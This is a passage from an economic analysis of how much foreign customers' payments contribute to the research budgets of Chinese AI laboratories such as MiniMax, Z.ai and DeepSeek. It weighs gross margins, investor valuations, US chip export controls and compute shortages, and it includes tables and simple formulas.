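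The suspension doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's reach among American businesses for long, since its share in Ramp's data was higher in July than in June. Foreign customers might have reacted differently, and Ramp has few of them. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing customers who relied on Fable with similar customers who didn't, and following both groups for some months after access returned.

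### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign, which urged people in early 2026 to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, is less informative about a rival country because switching from ChatGPT to Claude keeps the money in the United States. Only customers who chose a Chinese app or stopped paying for AI changed the total that American laboratories received.

Ramp's figures can't show how many people did this, because they cover companies and most of the campaign's audience was individual subscribers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among the businesses Ramp tracks in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. But OpenAI's share, which a boycott would have reduced, had changed very little over the previous year, while Anthropic's had quadrupled. On balance, Anthropic grew mostly by winning firms that were new to paid AI or that kept paying OpenAI as well.

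### Chinese firms and foreign models

Chinese buyers seem to care less about price than about control over data. CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference* describes a study by researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai of more than 28,000 exchanges between Chinese listed companies and their investors from January 2022 to June 2025. Many of the companies were slow to adopt AI when the best-known models were American, and sped up once DeepSeek became available. DeepSeek was cheaper than ChatGPT, but the researchers found that cost had not held the companies back. The companies most reluctant to use foreign AI tended to be those whose annual reports mentioned data most.

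The companies that used foreign models generally limited them to low-risk work such as customer service and translation. Investors seemed to approve of this caution. Share prices rose significantly when firms announced that they were adopting AI, especially in strategic industries, but fell or stayed flat when the AI was foreign.

American AI labs have few Chinese sales to lose. OpenAI withdrew from China in 2024, and Anthropic never offered Claude there. If a Chinese company stops using an American model for translation, it gives up a small and easily replaced part of its AI use. Much of the early demand for DeepSeek in China seems to have come from companies that had been waiting for a domestic model, so it took little business from American models.

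When an American firm stops buying from a Chinese laboratory that is short of chips, a Chinese company may take the freed capacity. The laboratory then loses only the difference between what the two customers would pay. That difference could still be large, because China's software market is much smaller than America's.

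## How much of a payment becomes research money

Losing a sale cuts a rival laboratory's research budget by less than it cuts revenue. The laboratory spends part of each customer's payment on the computing power needed to answer that customer's requests. The rest is *gross profit*, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the *gross margin*. If a laboratory with a 25% gross margin loses a $10,000 customer and no longer pays for the machines that served them, it is $2,500 worse off.

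MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so both publish accounts. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, and most public information about their finances comes from press reports.

### Sales and research spending in early 2026

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives the clearest evidence because it separates Chinese from foreign sales. Customers outside mainland China supplied $70.8 million of the company's $116.6 million revenue, or 60.8%. If those sales earned the company's average gross margin of 17.9%, they produced about $12.6 million of gross profit. That would cover about 4% of the $296.9 million MiniMax spent on research in the same six months. Gross profit from all its customers would cover 7%.

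Z.ai's gross profit was equal to a slightly larger share of its research spending, 12%. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million), gross profit of 252 million yuan and research spending of 2,131 million yuan.

Z.ai did not break these sales down by country. *AI prowess redefining business niches* (Cheng, 2026) reports that foreign customers supplied 11.6% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025. At that share, they would have covered only 1.4% of its research spending in 2026. The share has probably risen since then. API access is easy for foreign developers to buy, and it grew from 15% of Z.ai's revenue to 87% in a year. Dolphin Research reports that by March 2026 the company's coding subscription had more than 242,000 paying developers in 196 countries. But even if every customer had been foreign,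 their payments would have covered at most 12% of research spending.

DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan ($71 million) from January to July and lost about 715 million yuan, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says* (2026). Its gross margin was 82.9% on its API but 44.6% overall, possibly because it also serves free chatbot users.

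| | MiniMax | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January to June | January to June | January to July |
| Revenue | $117 million | 954 million yuan | 475 million yuan |
| Gross margin | 17.9% | 26.4% | 44.6% |
| Gross profit | $21 million | 252 million yuan | About 212 million yuan |
| Research spending | $297 million | 2,131 million yuan | Not published |
| Research covered by all customers | 7% | 12% | Unknown |
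| Research covered by foreign customers | About 4% | 1.4% at the 2025 foreign share, 12% at most | Unknown |

DeepSeek spent roughly 927 million yuan on everything other than serving customers, estimated by adding its gross profit to its loss. Gross profit from its customers covered about 23% of that.

Gross profit also has to cover marketing and administration, which cost MiniMax $57 million, nearly three times its gross profit. Even if those expenses used up all the gross profit, customers' payments could still support research, because a company that loses revenue has to cut spending or raise more from investors. If each company cut research, marketing and administration in proportion to what it spends on them, research would take 84% of the cuts at MiniMax and 88% at Z.ai. On that assumption, a $10,000 payment provides about $1,500 of research money at MiniMax and about $2,200 at Z.ai,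 where the API's gross margin is 24.6%.

A laboratory can lose more than this at first when a customer leaves. If it has already rented the machines and nobody else needs them, it loses the whole $10,000 and saves little except electricity. Z.ai attributed part of its improved margin to spreading fixed costs over more tokens, so some of its costs don't fall when a customer leaves. Over a year or so, a laboratory can rent fewer machines, and the average margin becomes a better guide to its loss. MiniMax's revenue was $86.1 million higher than in the first half of 2025 and its gross profit was $17.1 million higher, so it kept about 20% of the additional revenue after paying to serve the additional customers.

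American labs also keep only part of what customers pay. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic expected 63% for the full year, The Standard reports. If the hotel chain moved a $10,000 monthly budget from DeepSeek's API to OpenAI, DeepSeek would lose about $8,300 of gross profit and OpenAI would gain $3,900. To buy as many tokens as before, the chain would have to spend at least $25,000 at the price differences given earlier, and OpenAI would gain at least $9,750.

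### Faster sales in the summer

These first-half figures were soon out of date. Z.ai's management told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion in August, up from $1 billion in early July, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That is about $133 million (900 million yuan) a month, nearly as much as it earned in the whole first half.

At a 24.6% margin, August's sales would have left Z.ai about 220 million yuan. The company had been spending about 355 million yuan a month on research. If it kept to that budget, its customers were covering about 62% of it, up from 12% a few months earlier.

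The same calculation for MiniMax gives a smaller change. Its annualised revenue reached $800 million in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). At that revenue, and with its first-half margin and research budget, all customers together would have covered about 24% of its research budget, and foreign customers alone about 15%.

Both companies' research budgets have probably grown since then, which would lower these shares. Z.ai's margin may also have fallen after it released GLM-5.3-Flash in late August at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price. One month is also a short period to multiply by 12 for an annual figure. J.P. Morgan forecast that Z.ai's revenue for all of 2026 would be 5 billion yuan (Mo and Baptista, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*). That implies about 670 million yuan a month in the second half, a quarter less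 than its August revenue.

Still, the argument that customers pay for almost none of a Chinese laboratory's research was much weaker in September than in June. In the first half, sales grew faster than research budgets at both MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's revenue rose 283% and its research spending 139%, while Z.ai's revenue rose 400% and its research spending 34%. If this continues, the argument will weaken further.

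But percentages can mislead when one number starts so small. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) points out that Z.ai's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan in the first half of the year, while its research spending rose by about 540 million. The extra gross profit from customers therefore covered less than 30% of the extra research spending, and at MiniMax it covered about 10%.

### Payments through a host

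Depending on the licence, a customer who rents a Chinese model from an American host may send the model's developer nothing, or more research money than a direct purchase would.

Suppose the hotel chain spends $10,000 on Kimi K3 through an American cloud, and Moonshot gets the 30% share it has been seeking. Moonshot receives $3,000, nearly all of it gross profit, because the cloud provides the machines and pays for the electricity. MiniMax would need to sell the chain almost $17,000 of its own services to earn as much gross profit.

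| Where the customer spends $10,000 | Developer receives | Left after serving the customer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's API | $10,000 | $8,290 |
| Kimi K3 on a cloud that pays Moonshot 30% | $3,000 | Nearly $3,000 |
| Z.ai's API | $10,000 | $2,460 |
| MiniMax, average of all its services | $10,000 | $1,790 |
| A host that owes the developer nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Rented servers on which the customer runs the model | $0 | $0 |

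Moonshot asked for up to 30%, so the clouds may pay less. DigitalOcean's confirmed agreement shows that at least one American host accepted the principle of paying Moonshot a share. The K3 licence exempts small hosts, so they may pay nothing.

Kimi K2's older licence doesn't require hosts to pay Moonshot, so a customer could stop sending the company money by switching from K3 to K2 at the same host, while still using a Chinese model.

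In March 2026, Z.ai began exploring a similar source of income, according to Dolphin Research. Overseas hosts would offer its closed models and share the revenue from each call with Z.ai. A closed model gives the developer a stronger position than K3's licence does, because a host can't run the model until the developer supplies it.

### Money from investors

If customers covered only 7% to 12% of research costs at MiniMax and Z.ai in the first half, the rest came from other sources. MiniMax wrote that it had funded its cash needs "mainly from cash received from financing activities". In July both companies raised far more than they had ever earned from customers.

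Z.ai sold 19.78 million new shares, only about 4% of the company, at HK$1,588 each. This raised HK$31.4 billion, or about 27.2 billion yuan, which would pay for more than six years of research at the first-half rate. MiniMax sold HK$9.54 billion of shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares, according to 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (2026). It received about $2 billion after fees, enough for more than three years of research.

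DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised about 100 billion yuan, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). Moonshot's $3.5 billion round that summer was much smaller.

A customer's payment can influence these sums. Higher sales may raise the price that investors will pay for a share, and the company then gets more money for the same number of shares. The size of the effect can be written as:

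extra money raised = *e* × *K* × extra annual revenue

Here *K* is the money raised in a share sale divided by the company's annualised revenue at the time. The other factor, *e*, is the percentage by which investors' valuation of the company rises when its revenue is 1% higher. It is 1 if valuations rise in proportion to revenue and 0 if investors ignore revenue.

Z.ai raised about $4 billion in July, when its annualised revenue was about $1 billion, so *K* was about 4. If the hotel chain had been paying Z.ai $120,000 a year, Z.ai would have raised up to $480,000 more in July. The payments themselves would leave Z.ai only about $29,500 a year in gross profit.

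| Response of valuation to revenue (*e*) | Extra money from the July share sale | Gross profit in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480,000 | $29,500 |
| 0.1 | $48,000 | $29,500 |
| 0 | $0 | $29,500 |

Even if valuations respond only a tenth as strongly as revenue would suggest, the investor route brings in more money that year than the sale to the customer. But a share sale happens once, while the chain pays every month. A customer who leaves just after a share sale doesn't change how much it raised, and can come back before the next one.

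The formula also assumes that the company sells a fixed share of itself. If it needs a fixed sum instead, a higher valuation lets it sell fewer shares but doesn't give it more money for research. This applies Brendan Long's argument about his $20 subscription to a Chinese company. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have sought a fixed sum. Huxiu reports that it raised its target for the second round from at least 10 billion yuan to 50 billion, then 80 billion and finally 100 billion. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) attributes the increase to strong investor demand.

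Money speeds up research only once the company spends it. By the end of June, Z.ai had used more than 93% of the roughly HK$4.9 billion it received, after costs, from its January listing, though some of that went to commercial projects. It may find HK$31.4 billion harder to spend usefully, particularly if it can't get the chips it wants.

A high valuation also helps a laboratory keep its researchers. DeepSeek's April technical report on V4 listed nearly 300 authors and marked ten as having left. According to Huxiu, larger companies had been offering DeepSeek's staff high pay, while the stock options those employees held had no market price. At the first-round price, a new pool of employee options was worth about 17.5 billion yuan. At MiniMax, share-based pay already made up $28 million of the company's $69 million in employee costs in the first half. If its share price fell, MiniMax might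 have to replace some of that with cash.

### What investors were paying for

A customer's payments attract investment only to the extent that investors respond to sales. If investors were instead backing the Chinese companies with the best models, or following national policy, a foreign customer's payments would have little effect on how much they offered to invest.

| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
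|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About $74 billion, October, before the new money | $400 million to $500 million, July | About 150 to 190 |
| Z.ai | About $71 billion, end of August | $1.6 billion, August | About 45 |
| MiniMax | About $12 billion, at July's share price | $800 million, August | About 15 |

Investors valued DeepSeek at about six times as much as MiniMax, although DeepSeek had lower sales, so they can't have been paying for current revenue alone. The figures are from different dates, and DeepSeek's revenue may have grown a lot between July and October, but it would have had to grow about tenfold to bring its ratio of valuation to revenue down to MiniMax's.

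DeepSeek's first funding round is the strongest evidence that sales don't play a large role. The company's revenue in all of 2025 was only about 47 million yuan, judging by The Standard's figures, yet investors valued it at more than 350 billion yuan in June. One investor paid an intermediary 5 million yuan for a meeting with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got the money back after three trips to Hangzhou without seeing him, Huxiu reports. A state-backed fund that wanted to invest 3 billion yuan received only a company email address. With this much demand from investors, DeepSeek could probably have lost all its foreign customers that spring and still raised the same amount.

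DeepSeek's reasons for raising money weren't mainly about sales either. Huxiu attributes the round to the loss of researchers and the cost of building its own data centres. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos "spooked" DeepSeek and prompted the round. If so, this is an example of American progress prompting a rival to spend more, as described earlier. DeepSeek sought $7.4 billion, far more than it had earned from all its customers.

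Sales seem to have mattered more by the second funding round. In *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans*, Yang, Liu and Osawa report that strong revenue growth was "empowering" DeepSeek to raise that round and plan a stock-market listing. Their sources were people familiar with the matter, who may have had an interest in saying so while the company was looking for investors. But the claim is plausible, because investors have to hold their shares for years. Huxiu reports that those in the second round can't sell until 2029 at the earliest, and those in the first round until 2031. They need the business to still be valuable then, and rising sales are some evidence that it will be.

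Share prices in Hong Kong respond to several things. Z.ai listed at HK$116.20 in January, peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June and closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August. The shares it sold in July would have raised HK$2.3 billion at the listing price and HK$59 billion at the June peak. The difference is many times larger than what it earned from customers in the first half.

News about models caused some of these movements. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 9% during trading on 27 August after it revealed that it had made a popular anonymous model, later sold as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (2026). In July, Caixin reported that other Chinese developers' shares fell when Moonshot released K3. Other movements had little to do with models or sales. MiniMax's shares fell 18% on 9 July, when a ban on early investors selling their shares expired.

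Quality is hard to separate from sales in such cases, because investors expect a better model to sell more. Investors also learned about the anonymous model partly from its usage. It became the most-used model on OpenRouter on its first day, and over six days it handled more than 62 trillion tokens there and on the coding platform OpenCode. Foreign users might therefore have raised Z.ai's share price even if they paid little, and a company about to sell shares could gain more from that increase than from their fees.

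Z.ai wrote in its results that every sharp increase in revenue had come "after – not before – model capabilities improved". We would expect this if good models attract customers, but it doesn't rule out that revenue also helps improve models. Customers' money can only improve later models, so any effect would show up in a release months after the payment, and investors might already have provided the same money by then.

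National policy explains only part of DeepSeek's fundraising. State funds supplied just a small share of the first round. The second included two state-controlled telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). But Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors in both rounds. CATL has a commercial reason to invest, as The Information reports that it has been trying to sell more power equipment to AI data centres.

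This evidence suggests that *e* was close to zero in DeepSeek's first round and higher in its second and in the public share sales, though probably well below 1. Sales to customers should matter more once DeepSeek is listed and has to publish its results regularly, as Z.ai and MiniMax already do.

### What happened with medicines

Economists have studied whether larger markets lead to more research, mostly for medicines. The main difficulty is that a good product also creates its own market. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, demand rose for the drugs older people take, regardless of what drug companies did. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type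 rose by about 4%.

Pierre Dubois and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), using newer data from several countries. In their preferred estimate, a 1% larger expected market led to only 0.23% more new drugs. They calculated that it takes about $2.5 billion of additional revenue to support one new drug.

The difference is large enough to change the answer for AI. If foreign customers made up 10% of a laboratory's expected market and all of them left, the 2015 estimate would imply about 2% fewer new products, and the 2004 estimate about 34% fewer. The 2015 estimate seems the better starting point because it is more recent, uses better data, and fits what drugs cost to develop.

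Either way, the comparison with drug companies is loose. They respond to the sales they expect over many years, and this year's sales are only a guide to those. AI investors look even further ahead. Z.ai told its shareholders that AI might eventually serve markets worth about $30 trillion, compared with about $500 billion for software development. If investors believe anything like that, a fall in today's foreign sales would hardly change the market they expect, unless they took it to mean that foreigners would never buy Chinese AI.

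Chinese laboratories have also produced new models with little revenue. Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek together earned about $330 million in the periods covered by their accounts, about an eighth of the revenue that Dubois and colleagues found necessary for one new drug. Z.ai alone released six versions of its main model in about 11 months.

Drugs also differ from AI models in that a patent usually lets the company that developed a drug stop others from selling it for years, so the company earns more when the market grows. Anyone can host most open-weight models, so competing hosts may keep all the revenue from a larger market. This weakens the link between demand and research for models with permissive licences, though licences like K3's restore part of it.

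The medicine studies also compare one type of drug with another. When the market for heart drugs grows, a company may move scientists from a different disease, so the number of heart drugs can rise without more research overall. AI customers may similarly affect which abilities improve. Z.ai earns most of its money from coding and has concentrated its training there, partly because a computer can check whether code works. If foreign programmers stopped paying, Z.ai might put more effort into products for Chinese companies and improve just as quickly at those.

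## Whether money or chips sets the pace

Suppose a laboratory has plenty of money and 10,000 chips, all busy with experiments and training runs, and nobody will sell or rent it more chips. It can spend more on engineers or data, but each new engineer has to wait longer for time on the same machines. Economists would call the chip supply a *binding constraint*, meaning it limits the laboratory's progress and extra money adds little.

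Most shortages are only partial. If extra chips cost three times the normal price, an extra dollar still buys computing power, but only a third as much. The effect on one laboratory can also differ from the effect on its country. If only 100,000 chips will reach China this year and a new customer's money helps Moonshot outbid Z.ai for some of them, Moonshot speeds up and Z.ai slows down, but China still gets only 100,000 chips.

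### What Chinese companies may buy or rent

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and still bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell the older H200 to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips. She didn't explain why or say whether sales would resume.

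China's own government was already keeping most of these chips out. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Chinese companies wanted the chips in Hong Kong but lacked approval to import them, so more revenue from foreign customers would not have brought the chips into China.

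Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each approved company could buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Other companies rented computing power abroad, which American rules generally allowed as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

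The American rule of 19 November restricts this kind of renting. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

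The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". By Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, that is about 220 chips, or three full racks, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. How much the rule slows Chinese laboratories will depend on how many licences the bureau grants and how well it can check who is using the chips.

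### How much computing power China has

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated processing power. By this measure, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total, which implies that the total is roughly 2 million. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have added about 30% to that total.

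Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, this comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The most favourable figures in Epoch AI's range would bring Huawei to only 6% of Nvidia's total.

Huawei's AI chip output is limited mainly by its supply of *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it in 2028, its output that year would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A Chinese laboratory with more money could buy a larger share of Huawei's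 chips, but this would not quickly give Huawei more memory.

The H200 could make a much bigger difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Signs of a shortage

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July, which was one sign that Chinese laboratories were short of chips. Z.ai's rising prices were another. 李 reports that Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and late August, while customers' token use grew more than 40-fold, and that the company also raised the price of its coding subscription. A company with many idle machines would have had less reason to charge more. But Z.ai had also released better models, and customers may have been willing to pay more for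 them.

Prices on China's unofficial chip market are clearer evidence. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers could easily bring in more chips, they would probably have responded to a price rise this large by bringing in enough to push prices back down. The prices also show that some Chinese buyers had a lot of money to spend on chips.

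Laboratories can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using the ones they have more efficiently. Z.ai cut its computing cost per token by about 80% from the start of the year. If most of that saving came from better software, the same machines could serve up to five times as many tokens. This kind of progress depends on engineers, whom a laboratory can hire with customers' money.

### What extra money can buy

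The cost of computing power in China varies a lot with where it comes from. These estimates use Epoch AI's figures for chip performance and the prices that it and AsiaOne report:

| Source of computing power | Cost per H100-equivalent | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at its normal price | About $12,000 | Chip only |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About $40,000 | Chip only, at an assumed price of $20,000 |
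| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | About $79,000 | Whole data centre |
| H200 on China's unofficial market | About $111,000 | One-eighth of a server |

The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion and its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The rows include different equipment, so they aren't fully comparable, but a Chinese laboratory clearly pays several times as much for computing power as an American one.

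Z.ai made about $29,500 of gross profit on the $120,000 a year that the hotel chain paid it. That would buy Huawei chips with about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, or about a quarter of an H200 on the unofficial market. So Z.ai can still turn money into computing power, but at a poor rate. The payment adds to China's total computing power only if Huawei makes more chips or smugglers bring more in; otherwise, Z.ai gets chips that another Chinese buyer would have had.

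Smugglers seem to respond to money. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Renting may have been even more important before the November rule, but nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure is about a third of what China had at home, and the high figure is more than four times what it had at home. If the truth is near the high figure, chips were much less of a constraint until November than China's domestic supply suggests.

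Money can also help a laboratory use Chinese chips for training. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, but they can train on Chinese chips "with a cost penalty". Cunningham reports that Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. A laboratory that trains this way will need money for more chips, more electricity and engineers to fix the software.

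AI engineers are relatively cheap in China, where Ngai and Leung put their average pay at about $57,000 a year. If $10,000 a month from a customer gives Z.ai about $2,200 a month for research, as estimated earlier, that would cover nearly half an engineer's salary. Ngai and Leung also report that private investment in AI was 12 times as high in the United States as in China around the start of 2025. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but China might have had far less even without export controls, because its companies had less to spend.

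Money became less of a constraint during 2026, at least for the better-funded laboratories. In the first half of the year, Z.ai and MiniMax could probably have moved faster with more money, because they could have rented more machines. Then Z.ai raised about $4 billion in July, enough for around 50,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's cost. By the end of November it had money for years of research, while American rules had made foreign computing power harder to get. An extra dollar from a customer probably helped its research less than it would have in the spring.

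### The dispute over Kimi K3's chips

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300s, which belong to the Blackwell generation, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that buying them would also have meant getting around China's import controls.

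Moonshot had not answered the accusation by 29 July, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), a Bloomberg story on ChinaTechNews.com. Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips for training. American rules clearly barred one part of the alleged conduct, selling GB300s to a Chinese company, but it was less clear whether they barred the other, a Chinese company using the chips in Thailand. In its November rule, the export-control bureau took positions on past arrangements of this kind that Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge.

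Other laboratories may have done the same. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the publication that the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

If Kratsios is right, Moonshot used its money to get some of the world's best chips despite the controls, and customers who paid it before July may have helped. Its annualised revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, so customers were paying it substantial sums by the time it finished K3. But Moonshot's dependence on those chips would also be a weakness. It expects that losing computing power abroad would lengthen the gap between its major models from six months to at least 12. It made that forecast soon after raising $3.5 billion, so it apparently didn't expect its money to make up for the loss.

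### When customers take computing power from research

Foreign customers may slow a rival laboratory's research by using its chips, depending on how much they pay, how much computing power they need and how much it costs to replace that computing power.

Suppose a laboratory's gross margin is *g*. To serve a customer who pays $10,000, it uses chips that cost it (1 − *g*) × $10,000. If it spends the whole payment on more computing power, at *m* times what it paid for its existing chips, research comes out ahead as long as:

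*m* < 1 / (1 − *g*)

This assumes that research could have used all the chips that served the customer. With the gross margins given earlier, the highest price at which the customer still adds to research computing is:

| Laboratory | Gross margin | Highest price, as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, all services | 17.9% | 1.2 |
| Z.ai, API | 24.6% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek, API | 82.9% | 5.8 |

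For example, if a laboratory paid last year's price for its H200s and could buy more only on the unofficial market, *m* would be about 3. Serving another customer would then leave MiniMax and Z.ai with less computing for research, and DeepSeek with more. A laboratory that couldn't get more chips at any price would always lose research computing, but it could spend the customer's payment on engineers or data.

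A laboratory that can expand its computing power can give research more of it even as research's share falls, as OpenAI did in 2025. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and users that year, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But its total grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, so research's half in 2025 was more than twice the company's entire 2024 total.

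Chinese laboratories can't expand as easily, but they increasingly use different chips for customers and for training. Z.ai served GLM-5.3-Flash on a cluster of about 100,000 domestic chips. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training but should use Chinese chips first for serving customers. About half of Huawei's 2026 output is the Ascend 950PR, a chip it designed mainly for reading users' prompts. Using separate chips makes it more likely that foreign customers' payments help research without taking Nvidia chips away from training.

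Domestic chips have some research uses, though. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, and producing those attempts is much the same work as answering customers. Z.ai says that more of this training raised GLM-5.3's completion rate on coding tasks by more than 50% over that of GLM-5.2, which is the same size. Serving customers could therefore take chips away from this later stage of training. If more companies learn to do all their training on domestic chips, as Meituan says it has, customers and researchers will again compete for the same machines.

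Foreign customers probably do not slow Chinese research much. A laboratory can turn them away, as Moonshot did, or charge them more, as Z.ai did. It would have little reason to keep serving customers who slowed its research more than their money helped it, unless it wanted them for another reason, such as impressing investors before a share sale.

### Money from large companies and the state

Foreign customers' payments are small compared with what China's largest technology companies spend. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with American export rules. At list prices, the order is worth more than $35 billion.

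By comparison, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek together had annualised revenue of about $2.9 billion in the summer. Moonshot's daily sales had grown at least sixfold since K3's launch, which would put its annualised revenue at about $1.8 billion if the June figure is a fair starting point. A year of sales at all four companies, to Chinese and foreign customers combined, would come to less than a seventh of this order.

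ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can keep developing AI even if foreigners don't pay for it, because they also earn money from advertising, shopping and games. Foreign AI sales therefore matter less to China's overall pace. This other income doesn't help independent laboratories such as Moonshot in the same way. Moonshot can use Alibaba's machines only if Alibaba rents or lends them, and Alibaba also wants them for its own Qwen models.

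The Chinese state spends most heavily on chipmaking. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists three rounds of the national chip fund, worth 139 billion, 204 billion and 340 billion yuan, or about $100 billion in total. Provinces and cities also have their own investment funds. If more money could quickly solve Huawei's memory problem, the state would probably have provided it already, so payments from foreign AI customers are unlikely to help much with that problem.

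AI developers get less direct help, but local governments give some of them vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cost of computing power. With a 50% voucher, a startup can use $1,000 of revenue from customers to buy $2,000 of computing power. But Shenzhen, the most generous city, limits its vouchers to a total of 500 million yuan a year for all companies. Once the vouchers run out, another $1,000 of revenue buys only $1,000 of computing power.

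MERICS found that the Chinese government mostly leaves AI developers to raise their own money, so Chinese laboratories could not be sure that the state would make up for lost foreign sales.

### Huawei after 2019

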